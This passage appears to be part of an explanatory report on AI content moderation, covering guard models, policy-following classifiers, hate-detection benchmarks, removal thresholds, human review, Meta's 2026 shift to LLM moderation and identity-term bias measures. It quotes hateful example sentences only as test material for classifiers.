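### Guard models

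A guard model is an LLM that developers have trained further to detect a list of harms. Most check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. According to *Opir* (2026), Meta pioneered the approach in 2023 with Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained on examples in six categories of harm. Later guard models differ in what they look for and what they return (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, *CoPE*, 2025; *TRACE*, 2026; *Bielik Guard*, 2026).

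| Model | What it looks for | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 categories of hazard, including hate | Safe or unsafe, with the category |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment | A yes-or-no verdict |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Unsafe requests and answers in 119 languages | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 13 categories, including hate | A verdict and a score for each category |
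| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Social bias, profanity, violence and other risks | A verdict and a confidence score |

A newer one, described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, checks images as well as text.

Guard models are usually smaller and faster than general-purpose models, but their built-in definitions may not match a site's rules. A guard model that has learned to treat every appearance of "migrants are vermin" as hate will flag the leaked email even on a news site that allows such reports. Categories also differ between services. To compare three services on hateful posts, *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) had to match Llama Guard 3's hate category with two of OpenAI's categories and with Perspective's score for "identity attack".

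Some systems fall between a fixed list and a custom policy. Llama Guard's list of categories is part of its prompt, so an operator can edit it. Hartmann and colleagues count this as accepting a policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues are stricter and list only three of the systems they surveyed, including Granite Guardian, as designed for custom policies. A model given an edited definition may still apply the one it learned in training.

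### Models that accept a community's own policy

Several developers now train models specifically to follow whatever policy they receive. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download them. A community that runs one can keep comments on its own servers and stay with one version for as long as it likes. The developer then cannot do what Jigsaw did and change the model without the community's knowledge. The community still has to record changes to its policy, since rewording a prompt can also alter decisions.

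OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model reads the policy, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies to each text and get every label right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model.

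OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the model. It finds this kind of reasoning too slow and expensive to apply to all content, so it uses smaller classifiers to select what an internal version of the model examines. In March 2026 it published ready-made policies for the model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

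Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a model from the US company Zentropi, differently, by showing it the same text with different policies and opposite labels. For example, the leaked email could appear once with the label 0 and a policy that permits reports of the insult, and once with the label 1 and a policy that bans every repetition of it. The model cannot get both examples right by memorising which comments are bad, so it has to use the policy.

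The latest version, CoPE-B-S1, came out on October 22, 2026. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), it can check a comment against several policies at once without generating text. This is difficult because a model's answer to one question can influence its answer to the next. On Zentropi's own test of how well a model follows changes in policy, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, compared with 0.634 for the previous version, CoPE-B-A4B. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for that earlier version, warns that thresholds and policies tuned for the first CoPE model may need adjusting after an upgrade.

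PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, is smaller still. In October 2026 it joined a collection of open safety models run by the non-profit ROOST. Ponak and colleagues say it is fast enough for live chat because it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category without writing an answer.

### How well current models detect prejudice

The broadest comparison of the three LLM-based approaches is the 2025 benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues, which tested small trained classifiers, general-purpose LLMs and a guard model on text about nine characteristics, including race, religion and physical appearance. The combined collection has 46,781 texts, about 70% of which express bias. The researchers used roughly half for training and as a source of examples, and the rest for testing.

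The benchmark uses a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of biased texts that the system catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system scores 100. The LLMs and the guard model in this table received a policy and ten similar examples with each text.

| Model, 2025 | Type | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | F1 |
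|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Trained classifier | 4.7% | 22.5% | 93.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Trained classifier | 5.0% | 32.8% | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General-purpose LLM | 4.6% | 55.7% | 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General-purpose LLM | 7.5% | 55.2% | 87.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard model | 35.9% | 18.6% | 75.2 |

The F1 scores overstate how well the general-purpose models perform. Because so many of the texts are biased, a program that flagged every text would score about 82. Without examples, the general-purpose LLMs scored only 82 to 84. Even with examples, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B flagged more than half of the unbiased texts.

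The trained classifiers did better and ran faster. RoBERTa-base took 13 milliseconds per text, compared with 591 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 70B. Their training texts came from the same twelve datasets as the test, an advantage they would not have on a new site with different slang and targets. They were also worse at identifying every target when a comment attacked people for two characteristics at once. For RoBERTa-large, a larger version of RoBERTa-base, the miss rate for attacks on both gender and sexual orientation was up to 44 percentage points higher than for attacks on only one of them.

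Llama Guard 3's scores on individual datasets varied widely with the kind of bias. Its F1 was 90 on HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, but only 36 on StereoSet, a set of short texts about stereotypes. It scored close to zero on sentences that link jobs to gender.

The sample that Majumdar and colleagues took from the ImplicitHate dataset contained no unbiased texts, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 100. The scores therefore measure how much implicit hate a model caught, but not whether it could tell hate from harmless remarks. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 and DeBERTa-v2-XL was close behind, so these models missed only about 2% of the implicit hate. Llama Guard 3 scored 81, which means that it missed about a third.

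The general-purpose models in this benchmark date from 2024. In May 2026, Zentropi tested newer ones, giving each a written policy on hate speech. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the hate speech, and 88% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 91. Claude Opus 4.6 and Zentropi's own CoPE-B-A4B both scored 87, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 84. The guard models did worse, with ShieldGemma at 71 and Llama Guard 4 at 68. Zentropi sells moderation services and built the test from its own policies, so the results may favour its model, although GPT-5.4 came first on hate speech.

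In the same test, a good result on one policy did not carry over to another. On a toxic-speech policy that Zentropi calls unique, GPT-5.4 caught every breach, but 59% of its flags were wrong. Its F1 score fell to 58, compared with 80 for CoPE-B-A4B. Without the policy's details, it is hard to say whether GPT-5.4 misread the policy or the policy was too unusual to be a fair test.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of GPT-5-mini. The researchers used the model to label almost 8,000 machine-written texts about 34 social groups and compared its labels with existing human ones. The two matched for 86.4% of the texts. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score for hate was 86.5, about the same as the best older detector's.

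Its F1 ranged from 75 for texts about Asian people to 96 for texts about Christians, and was 76 for texts about Black people. Part of this gap could arise because F1 tends to be higher for a group when more of the texts about it are hateful. Researchers would need the rates of missed and wrong flags for each group to separate this effect from differences in how accurately the system classifies the texts.

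Neither of the 2026 tests measures implicit hate on its own. Becker and colleagues cite another benchmark, SoftHateBench, in which many systems that caught open hate failed when the hostility took the form of a reasoned argument. The benchmark uses hostile texts that comply with moderation policies, so a model that followed such a policy exactly would be right to let them through, and a site that wanted to catch them would first have to change its rules.

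## How a score becomes a removal

In the simplest scheme, the software scores each comment, removes those that score above a single threshold, and publishes the rest.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments and 1% of them break its rules. That makes 10,000 abusive comments and 990,000 acceptable ones. At a low threshold, the software has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, so it removes 9,000 abusive comments and 19,800 acceptable ones. At a higher threshold, recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.2%. The software then removes 6,000 abusive comments and 1,980 acceptable ones.

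Because so few of the comments are abusive, 69% of the removals at the low threshold are mistakes, compared with a quarter at the higher threshold.

Raising the threshold prevents the wrongful removal of 17,820 acceptable comments but leaves another 3,000 abusive ones online, a ratio of about six to one. An operator should therefore keep the low threshold if they think a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal, but raise it if they think the attack does only twice as much.

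The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rules, *m* the harm of leaving an abusive comment up, and *w* the harm of removing an acceptable one. Leaving the comment up has an expected harm of *p* × *m*, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *w*. Removal does less harm when

p > w / (w + m)

If removing a harmless comment is as bad as missing an attack, the threshold for removal is 0.5. If missing an attack is six times as bad, the threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14. This rule works only if each score is the true probability that a comment on that site is an attack, and Perspective's scores usually were not. The right threshold also depends on the action. A warning label harms an author less than deletion does, so a site can reasonably label comments that it would not delete.

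Removing an acceptable comment harms its author, who loses a say in the discussion, and the readers who would have seen it, while missing an attack harms the people it targets. Some users are exposed to both mistakes. For example, a Muslim user who quotes an insult to complain about it can have the complaint removed while the original insult stays up. The operator who sets the threshold may be harmed by neither mistake, and may care more about advertisers or the cost of handling complaints.

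### Sending doubtful cases to people

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a common arrangement with two fixed thresholds, one for removal and one for human review. In the example, the software could remove the 7,980 comments above the higher threshold and publish everything below the lower one. Moderators would read the 20,820 comments in between, of which 3,000 are abusive, which would take about 58 hours at ten seconds per comment.

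| Scheme | Abusive comments removed | Abusive comments left up | Acceptable comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no people | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| High threshold, no people | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 |
| Both thresholds, perfect reviewers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Both thresholds, reviewers right 80% of the time | 8,400 | 1,600 | 5,544 |

The last row shows the more realistic of the two mixed schemes, since the stand-in moderators in the HateBuffer experiment were right 75% to 80% of the time. Even these reviewers avoid most of the wrongful removals that the low threshold would cause, and they catch nearly as much abuse. But they make 3,564 of the scheme's 5,544 wrongful removals. Six in seven of the comments they read are acceptable, so their errors on acceptable comments add up to many wrongful removals, as the software's do.

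Moderators often have time to review only some of the flagged comments, and many sites show them those with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this practice with showing moderators the comments about which the model is least certain. The second approach consistently gave better results for the same amount of human work. A moderator will usually agree with the software about a comment scored 0.99, so reviewing it rarely changes the outcome. The drawback is that nobody checks the cases in which the software is confident but wrong, and a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it could easily be one of them.

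Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to moderators' workload. During a heated news event, a threshold that works on a quiet morning may send moderators far more comments than they can read, which delays the whole queue. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that decides what to remove, what to send for review and in which order people should review it. They also point out that the software learns from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only what the software selects. If the software gives a new coded insult a low score and no reader reports it, reviewers never see the insult and the software isn't corrected.

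### Equally accurate models, different removals

Two sites with the same rules, training data and threshold can still remove different comments. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights of the classifier's last layer and the order of the training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. The researchers kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model they had found, then compared how these versions classified comments from four test sets.

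The 35 versions gave conflicting results for 34.2% of the comments, a share that Gomez and colleagues call arbitrariness. A comment counts even if only one version differs from the rest, so adding versions can raise this share but never lower it. On average, any two versions differed on 8.3% of the comments, which is a better guide to what would change if a site swapped one version for another.

The two figures are consistent. If *k* of *M* versions flag a comment, the share of pairs that disagree about it is

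2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

On a typical contested comment, about 5 versions gave one result and 30 gave the other, so 25% of the pairs of versions gave different results. Since about a third of the comments were contested, the average disagreement rate over all comments was between 8% and 9%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second classifier and kept 16 of 20 versions. Arbitrariness was 23.9%, and pairs of versions disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the comments.

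Ambiguous comments explain only part of this. The versions disagreed more often on comments that human annotators had also disagreed on, but they also disagreed on some that every annotator had judged the same way. Disagreement also varied with the target of the comment. Versions of the first classifier gave conflicting verdicts on about 35% of the comments attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. With the second classifier, arbitrariness was more than twice as high for racist comments as for sexist ones.

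Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. They argue that it violates freedom of expression and due process even when its decision is right. The comparison is imperfect because chance plays a part only in training, and the finished classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Human moderators also contradict one another, so a site that replaced them with one classifier might well become more consistent. Still, if 30 equally good versions of the classifier would have published a comment that this one removed, no rule of the site explains the removal. The commenter cannot discover this, because it would require comparing the classifier with versions the site never used.

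The percentages would probably be lower on a real site, where most comments are plainly harmless and the versions would agree on them. Researchers built several of the test sets to be difficult, and the public model used as the benchmark was right on only 58% to 83% of the texts, depending on the set.

LLMs from different companies also often disagree markedly about the same content, according to research cited in *xList-Hate* (2026). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that such disagreements cluster around particular social groups. They arise partly because the companies use different training data and different ideas of what counts as hate. Whether a comment is removed therefore again depends on a choice of model that the site's rules do not mention.

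A site can reduce the effect of the random seed by training several versions of the model with different seeds and taking a majority vote, but this takes several times as much computing. It can also treat disagreement between the versions as a sign of uncertainty and send the disputed comments to a moderator.

### Keyword bots and shared queues on Reddit

Reddit's volunteer moderators mostly rely on AutoModerator's keyword rules. Comments it reports go into a queue that the whole team shares. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) identifies control as the main advantage of keyword rules. The researchers tried out a toxicity model on one Reddit community (subreddit), where it reported comments it rated as toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong. The researchers propose letting moderators write rules for when to trust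 a model, such as letting it act only on comments that contain certain words.

In a shared queue, moderators can overrule both the bots and one another. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied how often this happens, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

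When a bot made the first decision in a disputed case and a human made the last, the human had directly reversed a removal 93% of the time. Bots that acted first in disputed cases removed the content 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. The number of disputes the bots caused is less clear, because Alipour and colleagues report two figures that are hard to reconcile. They found that 87% of disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a human, but that cases involving a bot made up only 46% of disputed actions.

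Many of the bots' mistakes were crude. A racism filter removed a comment whose author jokingly called himself a "europoor". Another filter, which enforced a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". AOL's filter made the same mistake with the town name Scunthorpe, which contains an obscenity.

The dispute rate can be higher or lower than the error rate. About 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and restoring a thread after a temporary removal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. But a wrongful removal counts as undisputed if no human looks at it. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" even when commenters were talking about themselves, and moderators rarely reversed those removals.

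Human moderators also disagreed with each other, often about trolling, where the verdict depends on the writer's intent. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. In the 11,587 cases where one moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had been in the job an average of 51 days longer.

Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the final decision. They gave six models the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for the two outcomes. Half of the 24,000 test cases had ended in approval and half in removal, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 where a human had corrected a bot, and 0.51, barely better than guessing, where humans had disagreed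 with each other.

One possible reason is that the comment alone does not contain the answer. To check, the researchers trained a separate model and measured how much reading the text helped it:

information = log₂ (probability of the final decision, given the text) − log₂ (probability without the text)

If removals and approvals are equally common and the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.8 after reading the comment, the text has supplied 0.68 bits of information. If the probability is 0.3, the figure is −0.74 bits, meaning the text was misleading. The text supplied less information for comments that humans had argued over than for undisputed ones, and more for comments that humans had restored after a bot removed them. Many of the bots' errors were therefore easy to spot from the text, and a better model could prevent some of them. Predicting how disputes between humans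 end may require information that none of the six models had, such as the rest of the thread or the user's history.

The communities in this study had chosen to publish their logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so the one-in-seven figure may not be typical of Reddit. The data also stop in November 2022, before moderators had LLM tools.

### Meta's move to LLMs in 2026

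Meta is making a much larger change on Facebook and Instagram. On March 19, 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on LLMs and names Accenture as one of the contractors.

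In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to AI only where it has done better than existing methods in every test. The tests compare the AI's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. People will still write the policies and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. Meta expects the new systems to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

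In early results, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. But Meta's announcements in March gave no results for hate speech, and whether a comment counts as hate speech often depends on who is speaking and why.

On June 25, the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the takeover of that half to 2025, while a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's statement in March that it was only beginning to deploy the systems.

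People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it would save billions of dollars a year. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta denies that its main aim is to save money and says that LLMs moderate better. In its internal tests, the LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations than humans.

Both figures are relative. If human reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means 8.7 wrong, and if they get 30 wrong, it means about 26. Meta's statement does not include the reviewers' actual error rate. The figures are also averages, so the LLMs could be worse than people at judging hate speech, or at judging comments in Amharic, and still do better overall. Meta trained the LLMs on reviewers' past decisions, so they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

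Some employees report worse results. An insider quoted in the June report said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises further accounts, which the *Guardian* published on November 25. Employees said the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. They also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected the criticism, repeated the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

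These accounts do not show how often mistakes happen, since employees who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. They also do not contradict Meta's averages, because mistakes could have become rarer overall but more common in some languages. The loss of staff matters either way, because a wrongful removal does more harm when nobody is available to reverse it.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. That means fewer than 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. The rate is low partly because Meta divides the mistakes by all content, most of which nobody would think of removing, so it doesn't show what share of removals are mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, the higher threshold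 wrongly removes only 0.2% of all comments, yet a quarter of its removals are mistakes. Meta's figure also dates from before most of the change to LLMs.

### Appeals and audits

Even some of Meta's critics see good reasons to automate. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has pressed the company for years to make fewer wrongful removals. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could help reduce these removals, explain decisions better and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They added that the systems might also improve moderation in languages with little training data.

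CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) adds that LLMs could leave moderators more time for complex cases. Its example of such a case is the juice box emoji, which some antisemitic users write instead of "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A system that has not learned this code will process the emoji as just a drink.

The co-chairs want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight. EFF goes further in its eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers, the first of which is that automation should help human moderators rather than replace them. Software could flag comments and rank them for review, while people interpret the context. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Meta's plan to cut human review of some content by more than 90%.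 Following it would also be expensive, since moderators in the example would have to read all 28,800 comments flagged at the low threshold.

Other recommendations would leave more room for automation. EFF asks companies to disclose when and how they use it, audit their systems regularly for bias, assess the effects on human rights and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. It also says that users should be able to appeal and add context, that a human should decide the appeal promptly, and that lawmakers should not pass laws that in effect require automated moderation. EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, standards for platforms that permit automated removals only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in their accuracy.

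Appeals correct some mistakes, but only for people who file them. If one in twenty of the 1,980 authors wrongly removed at the higher threshold appeals and wins, 99 comments return and 1,881 stay down. These appeals also don't help identify abuse that the software missed.

An auditor can measure both kinds of mistake by taking random samples of removed and published comments. At the higher threshold, a sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 250 mistakes, enough for a fairly precise estimate, but a sample of 1,000 published comments would contain only about four abusive ones. To estimate how much abuse the software misses, the auditor must either take a far larger sample or include extra comments that scored just below the threshold and correct for this afterwards. Comparing social groups requires a large enough sample for each group.

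An ordinary audit of the overall error rate would still miss the arbitrariness that Gomez and colleagues measured, because their 35 versions of the model were about equally accurate. To find the comments on which versions disagree, an auditor would need several versions, which usually only the company that trained the model can supply.

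## Unequal errors when a comment names a group

A system has identity-term bias if it makes more mistakes on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) gave this definition in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, whose early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

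### How a word raises the score

The classifiers had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a test sample from the same source, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

More than half of the comments with the word were therefore toxic, compared with about one in ten overall. The same calculation gives 6% for "heterosexual".

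In a simple word-count classifier, a comment with no informative words would score about 0.10, the overall share of toxic comments. If "gay" were the only informative word, training would give it a weight of about 2.55, which would raise the score to 0.58. "I am a gay man" would then exceed a threshold of 0.5 although nothing in it is hostile.

The word is useful to a classifier because comments containing it were more likely than average to be toxic. But that pattern comes from people who use the word abusively, and the resulting errors affect people who use it harmlessly. A better classifier would use the rest of the sentence to distinguish abusive uses from harmless ones. By the figures above, the training data held only about 270 harmless comments with "gay", and Dixon and colleagues argue that so few examples do little to make a model learn the difference.

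### Adding harmless examples

To correct this, they added harmless text containing the affected words. They took it from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be free of abuse, and 99.5% of the 1,000 samples checked were. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough text to lower the toxic share to that of the whole dataset. "Gay" alone would have needed roughly 3,200 additions. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifiers were sensitive to length. In total they added 4,620 texts.

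The researchers then compared three classifiers: the original, one trained with the additions, and a control trained with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. The control showed whether extra data would help regardless of its content. They trained each classifier ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as the harmless "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all [group]". They inserted about 50 identity terms into each template, so the sentences for different groups differed only in the term.

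To summarise the unevenness, they added up how far the false positive rate for each term *t* was from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A sum of 0 would mean that every term had the same false positive rate. The targeted additions reduced this sum by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%. The matching sum for false negatives fell by 16% with the targeted additions, so the classifier had not become fairer to harmless comments by overlooking attacks on particular groups. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. False positive rates still varied between terms, so some bias remained.

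Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model's scores from unfairness in how the scores are used. If harmless comments containing "gay" score too high and a site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people's lives there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those harmless comments may appear sooner than others, which disadvantages people who write about other subjects. If the site publishes all the comments in one batch, the bias may not affect commenters at all.

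### Measuring the difference

The most direct measures are the false positive and false negative rates for comments about each group. Both depend on the threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that don't. They start from the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three versions compare different sets of comments:

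- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and acceptable comments about the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments about anything else with acceptable comments about the group. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares acceptable comments about anything else with toxic comments about the group. A low value warns of false negatives for the group.

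These eight invented comments and scores show how the measures work.

| Comment | About gay people? | Toxic? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother is gay and his wedding is in May." | Yes | No | 0.62 |
| "The gay choir sings on Friday." | Yes | No | 0.48 |
| "Gay people are disgusting." | Yes | Yes | 0.94 |
| "Two men raising a child? Call social services." | Yes | Yes | 0.35 |
| "The bus was late again." | No | No | 0.03 |
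| "Your argument makes no sense." | No | No | 0.40 |
| "Shut up, you pathetic idiot." | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| "Cyclists are a waste of space." | No | Yes | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags the comment about the wedding and misses the remark about the two men. Its false positive and false negative rates are both 50% for comments about gay people and zero for the rest. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Lowering it enough to catch the remark about the two men would also flag three harmless comments, and raising it enough to stop flagging the wedding comment would also miss the insult to cyclists.

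Each AUC here is based on four pairs of comments. The subgroup AUC is 0.5, because the remark about the two men scores lower than both harmless comments about gay people. The BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the wedding comment scores higher than the insult to cyclists, while the other three pairs are in the right order. The BNSP AUC is also 0.75, because the remark about the two men scores lower than "Your argument makes no sense."

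The subgroup AUC can hide bias when used alone. If the remark about the two men scored 0.70, the subgroup AUC would rise to 1, because every toxic comment about gay people would then outscore every harmless one. The BPSN AUC would stay at 0.75 because the comment about the wedding would still outscore the insult to cyclists.

Dixon's definition covers only comments containing an identity term, so it misses the remark about the two men. Borkan and colleagues asked people to mark which groups a comment referred to, so their data include comments that mention "same-sex marriage" but none of the listed terms.

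### Swapping one group for another

A counterfactual swap changes the group and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The example in Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, is a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The measure is a subtraction:

difference = score with "gay" − score with "straight"

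If the sentence about the brother's wedding scored 0.15 with "straight", the difference would be 0.47. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) applies the same idea to people's names, because a classifier can also learn to associate the name of a much-criticised person with abuse.

Testing a classifier by swapping the group named in a comment doesn't require a label for the comment, but both versions must deserve the same score, which is hard to arrange. People seldom mention that their brother is straight, so replacing "gay" with "straight" makes the sentence sound odd, and a classifier could respond to the oddness. Swapping groups in a sentence about slavery or the Holocaust would change its meaning.

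### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used their measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw trained with the added harmless examples. On template sentences, the first model had low BPSN AUCs for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian". The later model did better but still scored harmless sentences with these words too high. Harmless sentences with "bisexual", "trans", "queer" and "black" also scored higher than other harmless sentences, but not above toxic ones. A site could avoid wrongly flagging harmless comments with those four words by choosing a suitable threshold, but a site that ranked comments by score would still place them below other harmless comments.

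The researchers also tested both models on real comments, including about 450,000 that people had labelled for the groups they mentioned. Annotators had rated 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those about gay or lesbian people and 23% of those about heterosexual people. The rate for heterosexual people is probably high because people mention heterosexuality mostly in heated arguments about sexuality, and a toxic comment doesn't always attack the group it mentions.

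Harmless comments about Black, gay and Jewish people had the most inflated scores, and those about men, Christians and Asian people had the least. The later model was clearly better on comments of fewer than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Even on short comments, results did not improve for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. This suggests that adding examples helps mainly with the groups and comment lengths those examples cover.

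### HateCheck's functional tests

An average error rate does not show what kind of sentence a system gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering, in which testers check one function of a program at a time. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and wrote 29 tests. Eighteen cover kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones.

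Most sentences come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with a sentence's intended label, the researchers dropped the whole template that produced it, which left 3,728 sentences. They excluded jokes from the start because people disagree too much about whether a joke is hateful.

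The table shows the share of sentences classified correctly in seven of the tests. BERT is an early transformer that the researchers had trained on labelled tweets. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5.

| Test | Example | BERT | Perspective, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising attack | "[Group] are scum." | 91.4% | 98.6% |
| Implicit attack | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | 71.4% | 85.0% |
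| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 20.6% | 84.1% |
| Positive mention | "[Group] are great." | 21.7% | 54.0% |
| Counter-speech with a quotation | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6% | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur used in a friendly way | 39.5% | 28.4% |

Perspective did well on neutral mentions but misclassified nearly every sentence in which a negation turned an attack into a defence. Its accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups. Comparing the groups alone would therefore have made it look unbiased, even though it wrongly flagged most of the sentences defending them.

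BERT's accuracy varied by group. It classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly and about 70% of those about each other group. A second BERT model, trained on different tweets, was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. Since the two models had the same design, the difference probably came from their training data. A fourth system, SiftNinja, classified every neutral and positive mention correctly, but only because it flagged hardly anything. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

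Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a HateCheck test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences average nine words and come without a surrounding thread or an identified author.

### Five commercial services

The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues used error rates, word swaps and an attribution method to test the services that many sites buy. It compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+ and Muslim people, and women. The table covers three of the audit's four datasets: HateXplain, ToxiGen and the posts collected for *Social Bias Frames*.

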